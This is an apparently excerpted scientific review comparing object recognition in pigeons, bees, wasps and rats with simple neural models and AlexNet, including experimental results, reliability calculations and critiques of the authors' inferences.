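One experiment appeared to rule out the idea that pigeons recognise objects from a list of local features. Van Hamme and colleagues trained pigeons on line drawings with half of each outline missing, then tested them on the missing halves. The pigeons recognised these with considerable accuracy, although the two halves had no local features in common. Tufts University cites this result as further evidence that the points where components meet matter little. The result also suggested that the birds had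 worked out the structure of the whole object from half its outline.

Soto and Wasserman then gave the same task to a model of the early stages of primate vision, which represents a picture as a bag of features, with no explicit record of their layout. The model recognised the missing halves too. Soto and Wasserman infer that its features contain implicit information about spatial structure. For example, a feature that covers a large, blurry area could respond to either half of a sail's outline. The model also resembled pigeons more than people in other ways. Changes in an object's viewpoint, size and shading disrupted its recognition, as they do in pigeons trained on a single view.

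### A few pixels at a time

Drawings and photographs have too many features to test each one separately. Delius and Delius therefore used patterns of red lights on two panels, each with 5 × 7 lights, or "pixels". One pattern looked like a Z and the other like an H with an extra upright in the middle of its crossbar. Each had 13 lit pixels, three of which were also lit in the other. Three pigeons got food for choosing the Z and three for choosing the H. Once the pigeons were more than 90% correct, Delius and Delius tested them on 84 pairs of degraded patterns, in which some pixels were missing, added or shifted.

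A simple pixel count predicted the pigeons' choices fairly well. For each pair, Delius and Delius counted the lit pixels in the Z-like pattern that belonged only to the trained Z, and added those in the H-like pattern that belonged only to the trained H. Six of the first and five of the second gave an index of 11 out of a possible 20. After they allowed for shifted patterns, the index correlated 0.74 with the choices, accounting for about 55% of the variation between pairs. The three pixels shared by the trained Z and H made almost no difference.

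Some pixels seemed to matter more than others. Eight from the Z and six from the H each correlated with the choices at 0.30 or higher, and a count of just these 14 did about as well as the full count (0.73). This is not strong evidence that the pigeons ignored the other six, because a count of any 14 of the 20 would usually rise and fall with the total.

The 14 pixels also fell into six clusters, but these were a product of averaging across birds and disappeared when Delius and Delius looked at each bird separately. The clusters therefore don't show the parts by which a pigeon recognises the letters. Each pigeon had its own set of influential pixels, and the correlation between two birds' choices averaged only 0.47. Neighbouring pixels also did not seem to work as units. Pairs of neighbours in the same cluster correlated with the choices about as strongly (0.36) as pairs of pixels that were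 far apart or outside the clusters (0.34).

When the researchers turned both patterns by 90 degrees, the pigeons treated the turned Z as an H and the turned H as a Z. The pixel count predicts this reversal, which is hard to explain if the birds had learned the letters as shapes they could recognise in any orientation. However, they coped well with patterns shifted by one row, so they weren't just checking fixed lights on the panel. Their choices also depended on which patterns were shown together. They treated one X-like pattern as a Z in 91% of choices when its partner looked like an H, but as very slightly H-like when its partner looked like a Z.

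In an earlier, less rigorous experiment, the senior author and his students arranged seeds in the shape of a Z or a plus sign. After they dyed one pattern red and the other blue, the pigeons told them apart almost perfectly. When the students then mixed both colours in each pattern, the birds pecked at seeds of the previously rewarded colour almost regardless of the shape. In this small cue-conflict test, the birds followed colour, though they may still have been able to see the shape.

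### Local bias and hidden objects

Clark and Colombo (2022) argue in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees, and the Ground Below My Beak* that the usual experiments encourage pigeons to use local features. A pigeon's retina has two areas of sharp vision, each connected mainly to a different pathway in the brain. The bird uses one to look forward and down for grain, and the other to look sideways for predators and distant landmarks. In a small test chamber, it views the pictures at close range with the forward area, so the experiment mostly tests the part of the visual system used to find grain.

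Recordings from the pigeon brain fit this account. In a higher region of the forward-vision pathway, the combined activity of the neurons distinguished pictures better than activity at an earlier stage did, but many of the neurons also responded strongly to scrambled pictures, unlike neurons in primate visual areas beyond the first. Clark and Colombo conclude that the pathway stops at an intermediate level of complexity. However, a neuron that responds strongly to a scrambled picture may still be sensitive to layout, because it may respond differently to the intact picture. Clark and Colombo also doubt that side vision would reveal primate-like recognition of whole objects, and suspect that it processes the layout of the landscape, which a bird needs for navigation.

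Vallortigara and colleagues cite evidence that the local bias is a preference rather than a limit. In some conditions, pigeons learn a category based on global features faster than one based on local features. Later experiments also showed that pigeons can complete partly hidden objects and respond to illusory shapes, although earlier studies had suggested otherwise. People who see a bar passing behind a box treat the two visible ends as one bar, but pigeons in the earlier studies tended to respond only to the visible pieces. In one study, only 4 of 14 pigeons responded to an illusory triangle or square, a shape that people see between notched discs although it isn't drawn.

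Completing a partly hidden object is better evidence of object representation than sorting photographs, because the bird has to treat separate pieces as belonging to one object. But this shows only that the bird groups pieces into a whole. A pigeon that joins the two visible ends of a bar may or may not represent each end as a distinct part.

### Horridge's case that bees don't see patterns

Honeybees can learn to distinguish many kinds of pattern and apply what they learned to new patterns of the same kind. Horridge (2015), in *How Bees Discriminate a Pattern of Two Colours from Its Mirror Image*, argues that they do so by measuring a few simple cues, without seeing the pattern as a whole. For black-and-white patterns he lists six measurements, including the total amount of edge, the average direction of edges in a region and the amount of blue. Bees remember each measurement together with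 its position on the eye. On this view, a bee generalises because its few measurements don't distinguish the new patterns from the ones it learned, which Horridge calls "confusion" rather than a clever performance.

Horridge infers what bees have learned from the tests they fail. If trained bees can't choose between two test patterns, whatever they learned must be missing from the test, or the cues must cancel out. In one experiment, a group of 12 to 15 bees learned to tell a target with a blue panel, a buff panel and a black vertical line from its mirror image. Bees had been unable to learn a similar task without the line, because the border between the two colours produced no contrast in their green receptors. Horridge then tested the trained bees on altered targets, each paired with its mirror image.

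| Test pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Blue panels alone | Bees chose correctly, but less reliably |
| Buff panels alone | No preference |
| Black line on a buff background | No preference |
| Narrow blue bars alone | No preference |
| Black line with a narrow blue bar | As good as the training pattern |
| Black line moved to the outer edge of the blue | Preference reversed |

Horridge concluded that the bees had learned the amount and position of blue, the position of a vertical edge, and the angle between the two. They apparently did not use the buff panel, which filled much of the target.

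The tests are good evidence that the bees used little of the pattern, but two features of the method weaken what can be concluded from a failed test. Each test had 100 to 200 choices, and with 100 choices the bees had to score about 60% to pass. Bees with a real but weak preference of 58% would fail such a test more often than not. The scores also combine a dozen or more bees. If different bees had learned different cues, the group could appear to use a combination that no single bee used, just as the pigeons' pixel clusters existed only in the average.

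Horridge's explanation also gives some role to how the cues are arranged. Moving the line to the other side of the blue reversed the bees' preference, although both cues were still present. The bees were therefore sensitive to the relation between the two cues, even if they did not represent the whole pattern.

### Face-like patterns

*Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024) reviews experiments that suggest bees learn more about how the parts of an image are arranged. In one, bees learned to choose a photograph of a human face over a simple drawing of a face, and then preferred it to a photograph of someone else. When the experimenters turned both photographs upside down, the bees chose at random. De Agrò and colleagues point out that the bees might still have been using particular cues in particular places, which turning the photographs would also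 disrupt.

They find a 2010 experiment by Avarguès-Weber and colleagues more convincing. Each pattern had two discs for eyes, a short bar for a nose and a long bar for a mouth. Some bees got sugar water for choosing face-like arrangements, in which the distances between the pieces varied. Others got it for choosing scrambled arrangements of the same pieces. Both groups chose correctly between new patterns. When given a face-like pattern upright and upside down, bees trained on face-like arrangements chose the upright one and the others chose the upside-down one.

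Because every pattern contained the same pieces, the bees can't have relied on the presence of a disc or a bar. De Agrò and colleagues infer that the bees learned how the pieces were arranged. The experiment rules out local cues that ignore position, but Horridge's bees remember the positions of cues. A bee that measured only the amount of horizontal edge in the lower half of the pattern could often detect the long bar at the bottom of a face. It would also prefer the upright face to the inverted one, where the bar is at the top. Excluding this explanation would require scrambled patterns that match the faces on each such measurement in each region. De Agrò and colleagues add that the bees needed training, so the experiment doesn't show that bees have a special system for faces.

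The evidence for such a system is much stronger in the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*, which recognises individual nestmates by their facial markings. These wasps learn pictures of their own species' faces faster than pictures of caterpillars or geometric patterns, and they do considerably worse if the facial features in the pictures are scrambled or the antennae are removed. Some of their neurons respond selectively to front-facing wasps, and others to particular markings or stripes. Wasps isolated in their second week of life tend to rely on separate features instead of the whole face, but they remember faces about equally well, so accuracy doesn't reveal which strategy a wasp is using.

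### Eight neurons that generalise like a bee

Roper, Fernando and Chittka (2017), in *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors*, asked how much of the bees' performance very simple circuits could reproduce. Their models receive input from eight simulated neurons, two for the upper and two for the lower half of each eye's view. The neurons' responses are based on recordings from insects. Each neuron summarises the direction of edges over its whole region, so none responds to an individual bar or registers its exact position.

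The eight neurons connect to simulated *Kenyon cells*, which belong to the bee brain's learning centres. Each connection adds or subtracts its input with a fixed weight, so the models don't learn. To simulate a choice, Roper and colleagues compared the Kenyon cells' responses to the rewarded pattern with their responses to each test pattern, and took the closer match as the model's choice. Each Kenyon cell receives input from one eye in the "distinct" model and from both eyes in the "merged" model.

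To illustrate merging with invented numbers, suppose a pattern in the centre of view produces a response of 6 in the left eye and 2 in the right. If the pattern moves to the left, the responses might become 8 and 0. The distinct model registers a large change, but the merged model's total is still 8, so it doesn't distinguish the two positions. If the two halves of the original pattern swap sides, with every bar keeping its slant, the responses become 2 and 6, which also total 8. The merged model therefore tolerates changes in position but can't distinguish a pattern from this kind of left–right reversal. However, like real bees, it preferred the rewarded layout to a true mirror image, in which the bars also slant the other way.

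The table compares the results of the models and real bees, in per cent, on some of the 24 experiments. The easiest generalisation test compared new patterns that had correctly oriented bars in all four quarters with patterns that had none.

| Task | Bees | Distinct model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spiral patterns | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| Two octagonal patterns | 56 | 74 | 57 |
| New patterns: four correct quarters against none | 67–72 | 67–72 | 67–72 |
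| New patterns: three correct quarters against none | 65–74 | 58 or more | 61–72 |
| New patterns: four correct quarters against three | 63–73 | 56–60 | Failed in 3 of 4 tests |

Like real bees, the merged model had trouble with the spirals and octagons. It also did poorly at telling an upright cross from the same cross turned by 45 degrees, a difference that is obvious to people but that bees can't detect. The distinct model handled all of these patterns better than bees do, but lost the ability when the patterns moved off centre. Roper and colleagues suggest that bees may have given up some ability to tell patterns apart in order to recognise them wherever they appear.

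The percentages match closely but measure different things. A bee's score is the share of its visits to the correct pattern, whereas the model's score is an average ratio of similarities. Real bees also did better on several tests. They could distinguish some patterns from their left–right reversals (62% and 65%, compared with 49% and 52% for the merged model), and they rejected an unfamiliar chequerboard that both models failed to reject. Roper and colleagues think bees also use other information, such as symmetry or the way the image moves as they fly.

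The models show that generalising to new patterns doesn't require a state for any bar, or for the pattern as a whole. This supports Horridge's view that a few measurements can achieve a lot. But the models don't show that bees generalise in this way, because a richer system could make the same choices on the easy tests. The chequerboard and the reversed patterns are more informative, since they show that bees can draw on more than these eight neurons.

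## Comparing animals and networks on the same images

The simulated bee circuits were informative because Roper and colleagues tested them on the same patterns as real bees and could compare failures as well as successes. Other researchers have shown the same images to rats, people and networks trained on photographs. They record only the animals' choices, but they can read each network at every layer and so estimate how much processing those choices require.

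### Making the comparison fair

A rat in these experiments may learn from ten pictures, whereas an ImageNet network has learned from over a million. To make the training more alike, experimenters train a linear probe, a small classifier, on the output of one layer of the network, using only the pictures the rat learned from. They test the probe on the rat's test pictures, then repeat this for every other layer. If a probe on an early layer performs as well as the rat, the task doesn't require anything more elaborate than what that layer computes. The training is still only partly matched, because the layers themselves were trained on the million photographs.

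This method has lowered some estimates of how complex rats' visual processing is. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* (Schnell, Vinken and Op de Beeck, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which Vinken and Op de Beeck applied the method to three well-known experiments on object vision in rats. Early network layers matched or exceeded the rats' accuracy in all three, including a 2009 experiment by Zoccolan and colleagues in which rats recognised two objects across large changes in size and viewpoint.

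Rats also make mistakes on pictures they know well, probably because they get distracted, but a classifier trained on ten pictures usually makes none. Experimenters therefore add random noise to the network until it is about as accurate as the rats on the training pictures.

Even then, overall accuracy can hide complete disagreement. Here are invented results for three observers who choose between two objects, in per cent correct.

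| Test images | Observer A | Observer B | Observer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 90 | 60 | 85 |
| Rotated objects | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Dim objects | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Shifted objects | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A, B and C have the same average score, but across the four kinds of image, A's scores have a correlation of −1 with B's and 0.95 with C's. A scores highest on the kind of image where B scores lowest, so only C could be using much the same strategy as A.

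Average accuracy also depends on which task the experimenter chooses. Bossens and Op de Beeck found that people easily learned a nonlinear discrimination that rats never learned. But Vermaercke and colleagues found that rats did better than people at a task that involved combining two visual dimensions, relative to how well each species did with one dimension.

Scores for single images come from a limited number of trials, so some of the variation between images is chance. To find out how much, experimenters split the data in half, correlate the halves (*r*) and estimate the reliability *R* of the full set:

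*R* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

If *r* is 0.37, for example, *R* is 0.54. Low reliability limits how well anything can agree with the data. For two observers with reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, the highest expected correlation is √(*R*₁*R*₂). A noiseless network has a reliability of 1, so its ceiling with these data would be √0.54, or about 0.73.

### Bright places and object lobes

Knowing which parts of an image rats use helps us compare rats with networks. Two groups of researchers studied this with Bubbles masks, which hide random parts of a picture, and reached different conclusions.

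In 2012, Vermaercke and Op de Beeck showed rats a square and a triangle on two screens, with the same mask over both, and gave them water for turning to the square. The rats' success depended mostly on whether the lower part of the display was visible. People used much more of the shapes, as did a simulated ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the images. The rats may simply have compared the brightness of the two screens near the bottom, as rats apparently did in an earlier experiment by Minini and Jeffery. Zoccolan (2015) reviews both experiments in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*.

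But when the masks hid the bottom, the rats still chose correctly about 70% of the time, and their success depended on a region near the top. Schnell and colleagues repeat the rule Vermaercke and Op de Beeck suggested, which is to look at the top middle and avoid the brighter side if the bottom of the screen is grey. The rats also used similar regions when the shapes were half the size and appeared in different positions. Their strategy was therefore fairly flexible, but it depended only on brightness in particular places and didn't involve recognising a corner or a side.

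Alemi Neissi, Rosselli and Zoccolan (2013), in *Multifeatural shape processing in rats engaged in invariant visual object recognition*, found that rats used several features of an object. The rats saw one of two objects at a time and licked a left or right spout to identify it. Both objects were computer drawings of solid shapes with three lobes, shown at varying sizes, positions and orientations. For the object with lobes of similar size, most rats relied on at least two lobes, and many used the same lobes in all or most views. The regions they used largely overlapped with those of an ideal observer. For the other object, which had one large lobe above two small ones, the rats relied mainly on the large lobe. The evidence that rats combine several features therefore comes mostly from the first object.

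Zoccolan, who worked on the second experiment, suggests that the tasks and the objects explain the difference. When two shapes appear side by side, a rat can compare their brightness on every trial. Brightness is a poor guide when objects appear one at a time and in many sizes, because a large view of the dimmer object may be brighter overall than a small view of the other. A square and a triangle also have fewer distinct parts to use than the objects in the second experiment. Zoccolan calls this explanation speculative, because nobody had yet tested the same objects in both tasks.

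Another experiment supports half of this explanation. In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues (2015) kept the one-object task but used two objects that looked more alike, each a large ellipse with three small lobes in similar places. Their rats still used several features, but these were smaller and more scattered, and varied more from view to view and from rat to rat. So changing the objects can alter the strategy even when the task stays the same. However, the two experiments used different rats, and only three of the six in this one learned to tell the objects apart well enough to continue, so the results describe the more successful half of the group.

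Zoccolan points out that the rats may have detected only bright patches in a certain arrangement, such as the tips of the lobes, without registering which way each lobe pointed. The Bubbles maps therefore don't establish that the rats recognised the lobes as parts. The 2021 reanalysis gives some support to this simpler account. It found that early network layers were enough to match the rats in the 2009 experiment, which used the same two objects but varied them in partly different ways. A classifier using these layers can succeed by weighting a few informative places, even if two views of one object differ more overall than the two objects do.

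### Brightness contrasts in faces

A strategy of comparing brightness between places would not be unique to rats. Sinha proposed a face-detection model that makes 12 such comparisons, such as whether the forehead is brighter than the left eye. Most of these relations hold under a wide range of lighting, although strong light from below can reverse them. Schnell and colleagues used the model to test whether rats rely on such contrasts to tell faces from other images.

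The researchers trained rats with five faces that had 11 or 12 of the expected contrasts and five non-faces that had 6. They then tested the rats with new images, giving rewards at random on 80% of these trials to keep the rats motivated. Eight rats completed the experiment. If the rats had learned to choose the image with more of the expected contrasts, they should have picked the non-face whenever it had more than the face.

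| Contrasts in face | Contrasts in non-face | Predicted accuracy | Rats' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | Very high | Just above chance (50–56%) |
| 12 | 6 | High | Above chance (52–57%) |
| 12 | 12 | Chance | Chance |
| 6 | 1 | High | Chance |
| 6 | 6 | Chance | Chance |
| 6 | 12 | Below chance | Below chance (42–47%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Overall accuracy on new faces was 50.45%, close to chance. The contrasts did influence the rats' choices in the separate conditions, but the effects were small, and the rats did not show the predicted preference when the face had 6 contrasts and the non-face had 1. Schnell and colleagues conclude that the rats must have used other information during training, and may partly have memorised the ten images.

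A more detailed model that also measured the strength of each contrast had a correlation of 0.37 with the rats' accuracy across the 150 pairs of test images. The rats' reliability was 0.54. Pixel-by-pixel difference between the images barely predicted accuracy (0.06).

An earlier experiment also suggests that contrasts can't be the whole explanation. *Face categorization and behavioral templates in rats* reports that rats trained on a similar task stayed above chance when the researchers inverted the contrast of the images. Inverting the contrast reverses all 12 comparisons, so a rat that relied only on them should have scored below chance.

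Schnell and colleagues then read out AlexNet at 13 stages. Without added noise, even fairly early stages classified the new images well. With enough noise to match the rats' training accuracy, the best stage reached only about 65%, so a comparison without noise would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the network and the rats. The early stages agreed best with the contrast model. Later stages agreed better with the rats, up to the first fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. The rats evidently used some information that is missing from the 12 contrasts but present in AlexNet's later layers.

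Schnell and colleagues make two stronger claims. The first is that the later layers fully capture the rats' performance, and the second is that this performance requires no shape processing, because networks like AlexNet prefer texture. They support the first claim by dividing the network's correlation with the rats by the reliability of 0.54, which gives about 1. But a noise-free network could reach a correlation of 0.73, so a correlation of about 0.54 accounts for only a little over half of the reliable variation. The second claim is also doubtful. AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9% in the cue-conflict experiment, the highest of the four networks, so its later layers clearly contain information about shape.

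### Rats, people and AlexNet

*A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (Schnell, Leemans and colleagues, 2023) added people to the comparison. The objects had a body that curved inwards or outwards, with three spheres attached in a horizontal or slanting row. The correct choice was the object with the inward-curving body and the horizontal row. Eleven rats and 45 people completed the study. People saw each pair only briefly, to either side of the point they were looking at, which reduced the sharpness of their vision to roughly that of a rat.

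The rats learned about both the body and the spheres. They chose correctly 85.8% of the time when the two objects differed in both respects, 78.8% when only the bodies differed and 67.8% when only the spheres did. In the original pair, the wrong object was brighter. The rats did worse when the difference in brightness shrank, but stayed above chance even when it was reversed.

Seven tests then changed the objects' rotation, size, position or lighting. Schnell and colleagues used AlexNet to help choose the images for two more. They drew 10,000 random pairs and calculated how well classifiers trained on the first three and last three of AlexNet's 13 stages separated each pair. They used the results to build one test suited to the late stages and one suited to the early stages. The nine tests contained 287 pairs in total.

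| | Rats | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| Average accuracy on nine tests | 62.3% | 94.3% |
| Test suited to late stages | 56.5% | Higher than on the other test |
| Test suited to early stages | 64.8% | Lower than on the other test |
| Variation between pairs explained by all 13 stages | 10% | 25% |
| Stages that contributed most | Late convolutional | Fully connected |
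| Correlation with brightness | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Correlation with pixel similarity | 0.34 | 0.12 |

There is good evidence that rats and people used different strategies. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.18 across the 287 pairs. Chance variation can't explain such low agreement, because the reliabilities of 0.58 for rats and 0.63 for people would allow a correlation of up to 0.60. The opposite results on the two tests chosen with AlexNet are also hard to explain by rats being worse at the task, since that would lower their scores on both.

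It is less clear which part of the network the rats resemble. Schnell and colleagues say that rats use strategies found in the lower layers, yet the stages that best predicted the rats' choices were the late convolutional ones, the eighth to tenth of 13. These results are compatible, because the specially chosen tests compared only the two ends of the network. But the fit was poor at every stage. All 13 stages of AlexNet together explained 10% of the variation for the rats, and 13 unrelated predictors would explain about 4.5% by chance with 287 pairs. That 10% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, whereas the simple brightness measure alone reached 0.39. AlexNet was a fairly poor model of what the rats did, and its main contribution here was to help find images that separated rats from people.

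The study also tested rats and people under somewhat different conditions. The rats moved freely in their boxes, so the objects varied in size on their retinas, whereas people kept their eyes on a fixed point. Schnell and colleagues suspect that the variable viewing distance would, if anything, have helped the rats cope with changes in size and position. People also had instructions and finished in under an hour, while the rats had daily sessions, 1,115 in total.

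Both 2023 studies used AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. Schnell and colleagues argue that the choice of network matters little for their two special tests, because CNNs tend to agree on how representations change from early to late layers. That is reasonable for other CNNs, but vision transformers can exchange information across the whole image in their first layer, so their early layers are not necessarily local. The anagram tests also found large differences between transformers of the same basic design. Comparing rats or people with two such transformers, one that does well on anagrams and one that does badly, would therefore test something that AlexNet can't.

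### Pigeons and people using the same features

The Bubbles method has also shown some agreement between species. In *Applying bubbles to localize features that control pigeons' visual discrimination behavior*, Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) trained pigeons to tell happy faces from neutral ones, or men's faces from women's. The pigeons used different features for the two tasks, and both sets overlapped with the features people used in a companion study. Because the pigeons' features changed with the task, they weren't just looking at whichever part of a face stood out most.

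Such overlap may come from the images, however. If the mouth contains most of the information about whether a face is happy, any observer who learns the task will probably use the mouth. In a separate experiment, Gibson, Lazareva and colleagues trained pigeons and people to recognise four shapes, and found that both relied on *cotermination*, the places where edges end at a common point, such as corners. Edges that meet on a real object also meet in almost any view of it, so cotermination is a dependable cue in everyday life. But according to a computer model, other regions of these particular pictures were more informative. The images therefore don't explain why both species preferred the corners, which makes a shared bias in their vision more likely.

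One possible source of such a bias is hierarchical processing, in which each stage combines the outputs of the one before. The model of primate vision that recognised the missing halves of line drawings works this way. Soto and Wasserman argue that *feedforward* processing, in which information passes from one stage to the next without returning, explains many aspects of how pigeons recognise objects. They also argue that pigeons and people may both have inherited it. If so, the two species could favour the same edges because they have similar early feature detectors.

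People and pigeons still differ in what they can do with those features. Both have trouble recognising a bent paperclip from a new angle. Adding a distinctive solid shape, such as a small cone, to each paperclip helps people recognise the new views but doesn't help pigeons. An experiment that tested only one view might have found that both species used the same corners and missed this difference.

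### From matching choices to internal states

An animal and a network could agree on every image and still have different internal states. In the example of the red-winged bird, the classifier with a wing-patch detector and the one with a grouped state gave the same answers to most of the altered photographs. A rat and a layer of AlexNet could likewise match for different reasons. The rats that noticed when only the spheres differed may have had a state for each sphere, or they may have compared brightness at a few places where a sphere is normally present or absent.

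In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded from neurons in a series of visual areas beside the rat's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. Low-level information in the neurons' responses fell sharply along the series. This is evidence that the rat's brain does more than pass brightness values along, even if some of the rat's choices can be predicted from brightness.

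*Neural discriminability in rat lateral extrastriate cortex and deep but not superficial primary visual cortex correlates with shape discriminability* compares how well rats learned to tell pairs of shapes apart with how well neurons distinguished the same pairs. The researchers trained 12 rats to swim towards one of two shapes, with two rats for each of six pairs. The two measures were correlated in the lateral areas and the deep layers of primary visual cortex, but not in its upper layers. With only six pairs, a single unusual one could change the correlation considerably. The result also concerns whole shapes, so the neurons that distinguished them needn't have responded to any particular part.

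An experimenter could look for a neural state corresponding to one of the spheres by recording from many neurons while changing the sphere and the body separately. The state would have to follow the sphere across different bodies and positions, and stay much the same when only the body changed. Showing that the rat uses this state would require an intervention. Zoccolan lists optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light, among the methods available in rodents. The experimenter could use it to silence the neurons that carry the state and compare the effects when the sphere is visible and when it is hidden, as one would for a part detector in a network.
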